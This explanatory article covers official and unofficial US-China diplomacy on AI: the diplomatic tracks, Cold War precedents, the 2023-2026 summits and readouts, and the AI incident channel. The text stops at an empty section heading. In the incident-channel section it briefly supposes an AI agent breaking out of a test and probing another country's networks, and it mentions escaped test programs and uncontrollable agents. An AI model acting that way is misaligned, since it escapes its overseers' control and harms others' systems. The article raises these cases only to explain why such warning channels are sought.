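# Track 1 and Track 2 Diplomacy on AI: How Official Talks and Unofficial Talks by Experts, Scientists and Companies Work

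## What Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2 mean

Track 1 diplomacy means official talks between governments, whose participants speak for their states and can commit them. Track 2 means unofficial talks among people who hold no government office, or at least do not speak for a government, such as scholars, retired officers and diplomats, scientists, and company staff. Track 1.5 falls between the two. These talks are unofficial, but some serving officials attend, usually in a personal capacity. Governments and private organisations used such talks to address nuclear weapons and civil wars long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Americans and Chinese began to bring AI into their unofficial talks around 2018, and their governments held a first official meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024.

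The two countries lead the development of AI, and their governments do not trust each other about it, R. David Edelman said in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings. Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one of the unofficial dialogues, said both sides still fear some of the same things: a conflict that neither intended, and hackers or terrorists who use AI to break into computer systems or make biological weapons.

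### Official talks

The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* describes Track 1 as the work of diplomats and ministers who represent their countries' interests to each other. Unlike participants in the other tracks, they can make promises on behalf of their governments, and a government loses credibility if it breaks one. Because the other side will take anything officials say as their government's view, they keep to positions that their ministries have cleared.

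Outsiders usually see only the readouts of a Track 1 meeting, which are public summaries that each government writes separately. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both readouts, which differ slightly. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the word AI and prefers "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue". The White House meant AI in general, although elsewhere in the field superintelligence means a machine far more capable than any human. The American readout announced the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese readout "in November". These differences may be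 harmless, but a single readout gives only one government's account.

China and the US also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Only governments can enter into such arrangements, though scholars can propose them.

### Unofficial talks, with and without officials

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) distinguishes the two unofficial tracks by who attends. Track 1.5 brings together outside experts and officials acting unofficially, while Track 2 has no government participants. Neither carries as much weight as a meeting between governments. Jennifer Staats of USIP argues that officials who speak in a personal capacity can go beyond their talking points and float a "trial balloon", a policy idea their ministry is not ready to endorse. They can also keep talking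 when the official channel breaks down. In Track 2, she says, people sometimes speak more openly because no officials are in the room. Participants usually know their government's position well but are not necessarily expected to defend it.

Track 1.5 meetings bring together government officials and people outside government. In June 2013, Jim Marshall, then president of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), led such a delegation to Beijing for two dialogues on tensions in East Asia. According to USIP, a former national security adviser and a former chief of naval operations travelled with Pentagon and State Department officials.

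Sources define these terms differently, though. *Outsourcing Diplomacy* (Tracci, 2019) defines Track 2 to include officials acting unofficially, so the Beijing meetings would be Track 2 under that definition. Anyone counting dialogues or comparing their results has to check which definition each source uses.

Every unofficial dialogue has a convener, an organisation that chooses the participants, venue and agenda and sets the terms of confidentiality. It is often a think tank or a university. A common choice is the Chatham House rule, named after the London institute, which lets participants use what they learn but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else who attended. For example, a scholar may tell a ministry that someone at the meeting expects a certain weapon within two years, but not that the person was an admiral or worked for a particular company. Where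 the rule gives too little protection, organisers can hold the meeting off the record, which Chatham House treats as the stricter option.

### Where the terms come from

Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the term "Track Two" in 1981. It appeared in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, an article in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, in which Davidson and Montville (1981) argued that Americans and Russians could constructively discuss matters as touchy as arms limitation and covert action. Montville reasoned that if official diplomacy was Track One, unofficial attempts to settle differences could be Track Two. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, quotes Montville's definition of Track Two as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations". Its goals were to develop strategies, influence public opinion and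 organise people and resources in ways that might help resolve the conflict.

That definition gives public opinion a larger role than it has in most of today's closed-door talks on AI. Another part of the idea fits today's talks better. A report from Princeton University, which builds on Montville, describes Track 2 as a way to explore solutions without formal negotiation or "bargaining for advantage". Professors can concede a point in such talks without giving anything away on a government's behalf, which diplomats cannot do.

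Montville wanted to win over his own colleagues, many of whom thought unofficial dialogues were irrelevant or a nuisance. Such suspicion dates back to at least 1799, when, according to Jones, Congress passed the Logan Act after a private citizen, Dr Logan, went to Paris on his own initiative to discuss French-American relations. Under the act, a citizen can be imprisoned for up to three years for dealing with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States.

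Jones regrets the word "diplomacy" in "Track 2 diplomacy" because, he argues, people in Track 2 do not represent their countries as diplomats do, with very rare exceptions. He also doubts that any definition can cover every case. Some dialogues prepare the way for official negotiations, others run alongside them, and a few try to build an alternative to them. The participants range from people far removed from official life to serving officials "acting in their private capacity".

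### Dartmouth and Pugwash

The practice Montville named was already more than twenty years old. In July 1957 the businessman Cyrus Eaton hosted 22 scientists in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. They were answering a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists of every political persuasion to discuss the danger of thermonuclear weapons. Seven came from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, and one from China. The meeting grew into a permanent series. The organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, says a basic rule is that everyone takes part as a private individual, never as the representative of a government or institution. It also says that many participants advise governments on science or arms control, or have held or will hold high office.

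The Dartmouth Conference began with Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, who wanted influential citizens of the United States and the Soviet Union to discuss how to prevent a nuclear war. According to Philip Stewart's *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*, Cousins went to Moscow in May 1959, with President Eisenhower's blessing, and proposed the idea to the Soviet Peace Committee. The committee reported to a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and in October it gave Cousins permission to go ahead.

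Ten Soviet guests then spent a week with a similar group of Americans at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, from 28 October to 4 November 1960. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) lists a composer, a radiologist, an economist and a Baptist leader among the guests. The Americans included a choreographer, the former ambassador George Kennan, and two professors, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who joined President Kennedy's White House a few months later. The organisers consulted the State Department on their plans, and the Ford Foundation paid for the meeting. No news stories appeared while it lasted. Afterwards the participants issued a joint statement agreeing that such gatherings were useful and that they would hold another. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* explains that sessions at later conferences were also closed, and that the Kettering Foundation,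 which administered the conferences, published the substance some time afterwards.

Dartmouth, like Pugwash, required participants to come as private citizens. This was difficult for the Soviet side because Soviet law and practice put the state's interests above everyone else's, and Stewart writes that even the word "private" had little meaning there. Three of the ten guests at the first Dartmouth meeting, in 1960, were deputies in Soviet legislatures. On a strict reading of USIP's definitions, the meeting was therefore Track 1.5, although the term didn't exist yet and both sides had agreed to treat official positions as irrelevant.

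### The tracks side by side

| | Track 1 | Track 1.5 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Participants speak for their governments and can commit them | None, though serving officials hear everything at first hand | None |
| Deniability | Low: a government has to stand by what its delegation says | Partial: a government can disown an official's remarks, but less easily the official's presence | High: a government can ignore or disown the whole meeting |
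| Confidentiality | Closed session, then a readout from each government | Chatham House rule or off the record | Chatham House rule or off the record; the convener may publish a summary |
| Technical depth | Often shallow, because officials have little time and fixed positions | Depends on which experts the convener invites | Can be deep, if the convener invites technical people |
| Typical output | Readout, agreement, incident channel | Feedback on policy ideas, memos to ministries | Joint statement, draft guidelines, shared definitions, briefings for officials |

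Edelman stresses that Track 2 lets people explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. He also says that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every detail, so they rely on outsiders for them.

Track 2 talks do not always have this depth, however. In *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, Xu and Sun found that most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI up to mid-2024 were foreign policy and military professionals, and that very few came from industry or had technical expertise. Talks among retired ambassadors are deniable, but the participants do not necessarily know more about AI than serving ambassadors do.

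### Hard cases

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, retired from the Air Force, and joined a series of US-China Track 2 talks around 2020. The group met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the American team met Pentagon officials from policy and technology offices before it left, and was due to meet them again afterwards. Shanahan held no office, and has since worked as a consultant and think-tank fellow, according to CNAS (2026), one of those think tanks. The talks were still Track 2 despite the meetings with officials, because he could promise nothing on the Pentagon's behalf.

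But if the Pentagon had instructed him on what to say, the meeting would have served as a back channel between governments, whatever the invitation called it. Participants from the other side cannot tell a briefing from an instruction, so they may well take a retired general's opinion as a hint of official thinking. That weakens the deniability that Track 2 is meant to offer.

In the same article, an American participant recalled that "a Chinese official" had once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a 75% safety level would be enough for a weapon. If the man was a serving official, that session was Track 1.5. But DefenseScoop also calls its retired American sources "officials", so the word is weak evidence that he was still in government.

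A scholar at a state university who also does research for ministries raises the Dartmouth problem again. She holds no government post and cannot commit the state, so her presence doesn't move a meeting out of Track 2. But the label doesn't show how independent she is. Staats observes that participants need not defend their government's position, which is harder to rely on when the government is both the scholar's employer and her client. Her closeness to the government is also useful, because her account of the meeting is more likely to reach someone who can act on it. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to an American whose institute depends on Pentagon contracts.

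A leaders' summit is still Track 1 when company executives attend, because the leaders speak for states and an executive can commit only the company. Executives also need the host's invitation, and Edelman notes that in UN usage "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited.

Governments also convene scientists for meetings and reports, but their involvement doesn't necessarily make the results Track 1. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in 2024 with the support of other governments. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any of those governments, and its chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists people from universities, the Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group, and Japan's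 AI Safety Institute, a government body. Both documents have official backing but commit no state to anything, so Track 1.5 is the least bad label for them.

The UN's groups of governmental experts are closer to Track 1 because governments nominate the members. But Edelman, who worked for years in one on cybersecurity, compares it to Track 2 because governments could adopt parts of its findings or none of them.

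### Why AI strains the scheme

Montville's two tracks assume that the state has both the authority and the relevant knowledge. That was roughly true of nuclear weapons. A delegate who negotiated over missiles worked for the government that owned them, and could find out how many there were. With AI, companies have most of the knowledge. Edelman calls AI a private-sector invention, made with much help from academia, and says no state has a monopoly on it.

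The gap is widest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. The most advanced systems stay inside company laboratories for months before release, according to a research summary that accompanies *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Washington think tank IAPS. An official may therefore arrive at a meeting knowing less about his own country's best model than a junior engineer at the company that built it.

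Much of this technology is dual use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military ends, or more broadly both helpful and harmful ones. A model that writes good software can also write software for a cyberattack. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) names two resulting dangers for unofficial talks. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use capabilities, and the other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals how capable their country's AI is against their government's wishes. The engineers who could make a Track 2 meeting technically worthwhile could also reveal the most. Guest and Williams add that the engineers' employers may worry about this as much as governments do.

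States still have real power over the companies, because they can regulate them and restrict what they sell. In October 2022, for instance, the United States imposed sweeping export controls on chips to China. Such controls forbid the sale abroad of the advanced processors used to train and run AI models, or require a license for it. Only governments can negotiate over these rules, so companies' knowledge does not make Track 1 redundant.

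Confidence-building measures are steps that lower the fear of hostile intent between rivals, such as hotlines or advance notice of military exercises. In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on how to adapt them to AI. The workshop's proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), propose crisis hotlines, sharing of incident reports, published descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it, marks that identify AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and tests. They conclude that many of these measures will have to involve more than governments, since most developers of such models are not governments, and that both companies and states could carry them out.

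The incident channel of September 2026 is a measure of this kind and belongs to Track 1. But if a model misbehaves inside a company, the company's staff will probably notice first, and the official using the channel can pass on only what the staff have told the government.

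## Official talks between governments

Rival governments rarely open talks on a subject as sensitive as AI until their leaders have agreed to them. Each government then chooses an agency to lead, and the two agencies settle an agenda and send delegations. After the meeting, each side publishes its own account, and officials either follow up on the talks or let them end. The United States and China have gone through this sequence twice on AI, first under President Biden in 2023 and 2024 and again under President Trump in 2026.

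| Date | Place | Who met | Public result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials of both governments | Two readouts, no agreement |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
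| 20 September 2026 | New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First talks of the new round |
| Late September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | An understanding on military AI, by Bessent's account |

### The leaders' mandate

At Woodside, south of San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. They did not choose an agency, set a date or list topics, and officials took six months to arrange a meeting.

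Such a mandate lets officials discuss matters they would otherwise avoid, and it can also give them a deadline. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who co-hosts the Brookings podcast, pointed out that when Trump and Xi announced an AI dialogue in Beijing, they already knew they would meet again in Washington in September. He thought they were telling their officials to have some progress to show by then.

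The first mandate for US-China talks on AI did not outlast the Biden administration. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, many people expected Trump to restart the talks, but his government was lukewarm and dealt with China mainly over chip exports and computing power. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article on AI safety in China, reports that the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after Geneva.

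The leaders returned to the subject in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, told reporters that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had published nothing about it by then, so the American view of the dialogue's mandate has to be inferred from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but also that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

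American officials would have had trouble telling from those two interviews how far the president wanted the talks to go. Bessent also said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. China never confirmed that timetable, and they began after eighteen weeks.

### Choosing who leads

Each government's choice of lead agency shows what it thinks the talks are for. In 2024, the National Security Council, the president's security staff, and the State Department led the American side and brought officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator attended in support, although agencies like these normally handle the technical side of AI governance.

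Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw AI as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks. Neither government published its instructions, so the inference is based on who attended, but the readouts are consistent with it. A diplomat responsible for relations with America can count a civil meeting as a success, whereas someone who works on AI safety would want an answer about a particular risk.

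In 2026 both governments handed the AI talks to their economic officials. Bessent led for the United States, and his counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's trade negotiations. When Axios asked why a finance minister should handle AI safety, an American official replied that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were already the main people dealing with China, according to a Chinese summary of the Axios report, 凤凰网's (Phoenix's) *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Bessent also had some standing with the AI industry because he had helped to calm a quarrel between the White House and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

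The Chinese Commerce Ministry confirmed the new arrangement on 24 September. Its spokesman described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", with He and Bessent as the lead officials, and said that later work would go through the same mechanism. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried his remarks in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Two weeks later, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to "the competent department", as Wallstreetcn reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. That may have been a routine way to avoid the question, but it also suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which led in Geneva, was no longer in charge of the dialogue.

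The advantages of this arrangement are that a vice-premier and a cabinet secretary can settle matters that the Geneva delegations would have had to refer to their superiors, and that the two teams already knew each other, since the New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations. The drawback is that the principals have to divide their time between AI, tariffs and rare earths. Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions. A warning about a dangerous model is worth giving whatever the other side does on trade, but officials who handle both may be tempted to withhold a warning to gain a trade concession, although no published evidence shows that they have.

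### Settling the agenda

Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had not done the diplomatic groundwork and arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side protested American restrictions on China's AI industry, especially export controls on chips.

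Geopolitechs judges the same meeting more favourably. It compares the meeting to setting up a table, and considers it meaningful that the two governments could calmly discuss AI safety when relations were so tense. Both judgements are second-hand, since Hass had left government years earlier and Geopolitechs relied on what the two sides made public. They are also compatible, because a first meeting can be worth holding even if it is badly prepared. Hass concludes that in 2026 officials should align their agendas before they meet. He thought the most promising topics were cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. His colleague Edelman added biological weapons, though he doubted that Trump and Xi could talk about something so sensitive.

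A Chinese official and two scholars hinted at what China might accept. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who takes part in an unofficial dialogue with Brookings, thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and recommended narrow topics in which the risks are clearly shared. Her examples were exchanges on how to test models, exercises based on imagined incidents, and agreement on terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured exchanges on testing and incident reports, but warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into assessment schemes that the United States had defined alone. The two scholars' opinions do not bind the government.

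By September the Americans had widened their own list, and Bessent expected the New York talks to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a company keeps a closed one on its own computers and can monitor or refuse its users. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Better security at the laboratories might achieve that for closed models, but a government would have to stop companies from publishing open ones. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open, and Cai had already warned against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models.

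The American side kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese delegation had pressed hardest on these controls in Geneva, so excluding them probably made it easier to agree on a small practical measure. It also meant that the talks did not address what China regards as the main American threat to its AI industry.

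It is hard to judge how well the two sides had prepared this time. Three days before the meeting, people familiar with the plans told Axios that the agenda was still flexible. They presented this as an advantage that left room for substantive discussion, but Hass would presumably have preferred a firmer agenda. The governments also disagreed in public about how serious the danger was. American AI executives had been calling for slower development and for coordination with China on safety standards. That same week, the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected the calls to slow down and warned against spreading panic. The Trump administration had also rejected the calls to slow down.

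### The meeting and the two readouts

The New York talks, where AI was one of several items, took place at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Greer joined Bessent and He, and the participants expected to be there all day, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

Xinhua, China's state news agency, published an account that same weekend, which China Daily reprinted as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Despite the headline, the text is almost entirely about trade. Its last sentence reads, "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Bessent gave reporters much more detail, according to *美中官員先會面 貝森特:討論設立美中AI對話機制* from the Chinese-language American broadcaster ETTV (東森美洲電視). He described an American proposal for a standing AI dialogue and said the two sides would discuss how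 to define the major dangers of AI, including agents that nobody can control. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs or sending messages.

The accounts also differed on the incident channel. Stanciuc wrote on the morning after the talks that Bessent had proposed it and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Later that day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had already agreed to open a line for AI safety incidents, according to 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China confirmed it only on 26 September, after the leaders had met, so for most of that week the American side was the only source for what the two governments had agreed.

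The Geneva readouts had also differed. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", with "candid" being the word diplomats usually use for open disagreement. They wanted to keep channels open in order to manage competition responsibly. The Chinese called the discussion "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and presented the meeting as part of carrying out the consensus that the two presidents had reached in California. They also argued that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, a position Washington did not adopt.

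After the Washington summit the two texts came much closer, to the point that most of the wording is identical. The American one is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published late on the night of Friday 25 September. China's State Council published its English text the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both:

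| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "The two countries established" it | "The two sides agree[d] on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
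| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Officials on the two sides must have worked from a common draft, or something close to it. That is progress from Geneva, where the readouts had little in common besides the word "constructive". The purpose stated in both texts is modest, since an exchange of views does not oblige either side to change anything.

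The difference in the first row may come from translation, since Chinese verbs do not mark tense. But it leaves unclear whether the dialogue already existed on 26 September or officials still had to set it up. The American "by" would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese "in" set it for the month of the next summit.

The two accounts clearly contradict each other only on the name for AI. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text has no sign of this agreement, so perhaps Beijing's negotiators agreed only that the Americans could use their own term.

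### Following up

Readouts commit officials to very little, so a meeting's value depends on what they do next. U.S. and Chinese officials held no second session after Geneva. Instead, at their last meeting, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had confirmed at leader level that AI should not be allowed to decide on a nuclear strike. Unofficial groups had worked on the idea beforehand.

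The sentence covers only one decision and leaves each country free to use AI in early-warning systems, in planning, or in sorting the information a president would act on. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and would rather add detailed rules on risk assessment and bring in Britain, France and Russia. The leaders also set up no way to check compliance, and designing one would be difficult because neither military will show the other its command software.

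It isn't clear how much of this resulted from the Geneva talks. The newsletter article on Chinese experts credits the 2024 dialogue with the nuclear statement, but the statement came six months later, after other contacts, and the Geneva readouts do not mention an agreement in preparation. The two leaders' time in office together was also ending, which may have made them more willing to sign something.

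The follow-up in 2026 was faster because the leaders had arranged to meet so often. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation in New York, that the summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

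On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. A reporter asked Mao Ning that day whether the agreement would affect the summit. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" small circles, and that the two sides were in touch about the leaders' meeting (曾 [Zeng], 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The summit went ahead on 19 November, and both governments evidently thought they could continue the chip dispute and the dialogue at the same time.

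#### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Most of what is publicly known about military AI at Shenzhen comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the following day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length. He described the understanding in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

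These are different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part each time an air-defence system chose a target. Under the third, a commander could order an operation and leave AI to select every target in it. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean giving the order or only watching a screen. On any reading, the understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But a rule for armed forces needs exact terms. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

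At Shenzhen, Xi urged both governments to deal with the dangers AI poses to security and to make sure that people stay in charge of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His public remarks support the general principle but do not confirm Bessent's wording about military operations. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

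#### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both September texts promised an exchange in November, which the Associated Press report carried by ABC News described as a dialogue specific to AI. Neither government appears to have announced such a session apart from the summit. Some reporters had not expected one. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), an agency report on the White House fact sheet, took the "next exchange" to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech of 10 November supports that reading.

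The presidents' conversation, together with whatever their ministers discussed alongside it, therefore most likely served as the November exchange. Specialists may also have met without announcing it. If they did not, the two governments have technically kept their promise, but nobody has yet met to compare methods of testing models, which is the part of the dialogue that needs engineers.

Trump and Xi's next opportunity to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where they are due to meet for the fourth time this year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had stripped down the G20's agenda and regarded the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. AsiaOne lists two trade issues left over for Miami: tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future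 of the tariff truce. AI may well come up, but neither government has announced plans for an AI session there.

### The incident channel

The most concrete product of the official talks is the incident channel. Bessent's idea is that either side could promptly warn the other when one of its own models is involved in something serious. Xiao Qian warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system in the other for a deliberate attack. If an American agent broke out of a test and began to probe Chinese computer networks, a quick message from Washington might keep Beijing from treating it as an act of the US government.

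The other details have not been settled, or at least not published. When the agreement came out, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nearly two months later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

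The threshold for reporting is probably the hardest of these to settle. If it is low, officials will have to report every escaped test program, and the rival will learn something about what the model can do from each report. If it is high, a government can persuade itself that an embarrassing event does not qualify. Staffing matters because finance officials negotiated the channel, but a warning about a cyberattack in progress has to reach people who defend networks, and may have to reach the military. The receiving side also needs to know whether it must acknowledge the warning, provide technical help, or pause before it retaliates.

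In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. The two governments could send these notices over a hotline that had been in service since 1963. Negotiators could write a similar threshold and duty to act into an AI agreement, but a serious AI incident is much harder to define than a nuclear detonation.

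The United States and China have set up several crisis lines, but their record is poor. The two countries agreed on a direct link between their presidents in 1998. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, but for hours the American embassy could not get senior Chinese officials to take its calls. The two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotlines, the phones rang for hours in an empty room. When an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers, but Beijing refused.

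The equipment worked in these cases, but the Chinese side was unwilling to answer. Chinese officers generally cannot speak for their government in a crisis until the political leadership has decided on a position, which takes time. Beijing also cuts off contact as a form of protest. It suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only at the Woodside summit fifteen months later. In September 2026 the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which addresses this older problem, though China's one-page statement gave few details of the memorandum.

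An AI warning might fare somewhat better. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans were calling about incidents for which each side blamed the other, and answering could have made Beijing look weak. Under Bessent's scheme, the caller would be reporting trouble with its own model, and the receiver would at first only have to listen. A written message to an office staffed day and night would suit this better than a telephone call between ministers, who would need instructions before they spoke. The United States and the Soviet Union set up centres of this kind in 1987 to send each other routine notices about missiles. But the sender of an AI warning would have to admit to a rival, quickly and perhaps before knowing the facts, that it had lost control of something.

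### Talks among many governments

Governments also discuss AI in larger groups. On 1 November 2023, two weeks before the Woodside summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a meeting Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberately or by accident, and that they should identify the risks together and base their policies on evidence. The declaration imposed no obligations and created no enforcement body, but it started a series of summits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain declined.

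The United Nations offers a more permanent forum, open to every member state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to supply it with evidence. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess research without recommending policy. The mandate excludes military uses, so it does not cover the matters Bessent described after Shenzhen. China wants the UN to play the central role. Its Foreign Ministry repeated this on 28 September 2026 in a statement that also promised to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump again rejected global regulation of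 AI, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

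## Unofficial talks among security experts

Scholars, retired officers and former officials from the United States and China had been discussing military AI for more than four years before their governments first met about it in Geneva. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank in Beijing, run the best-documented series of talks. They held the first round in October 2019 and the fourteenth in February 2026. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private mediation organisation in Geneva, also hold talks with European experts. A third group, mainly Americans and Chinese, met in Thailand in May 2024 to work on how armed forces should test AI.

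### Starting and paying for a series

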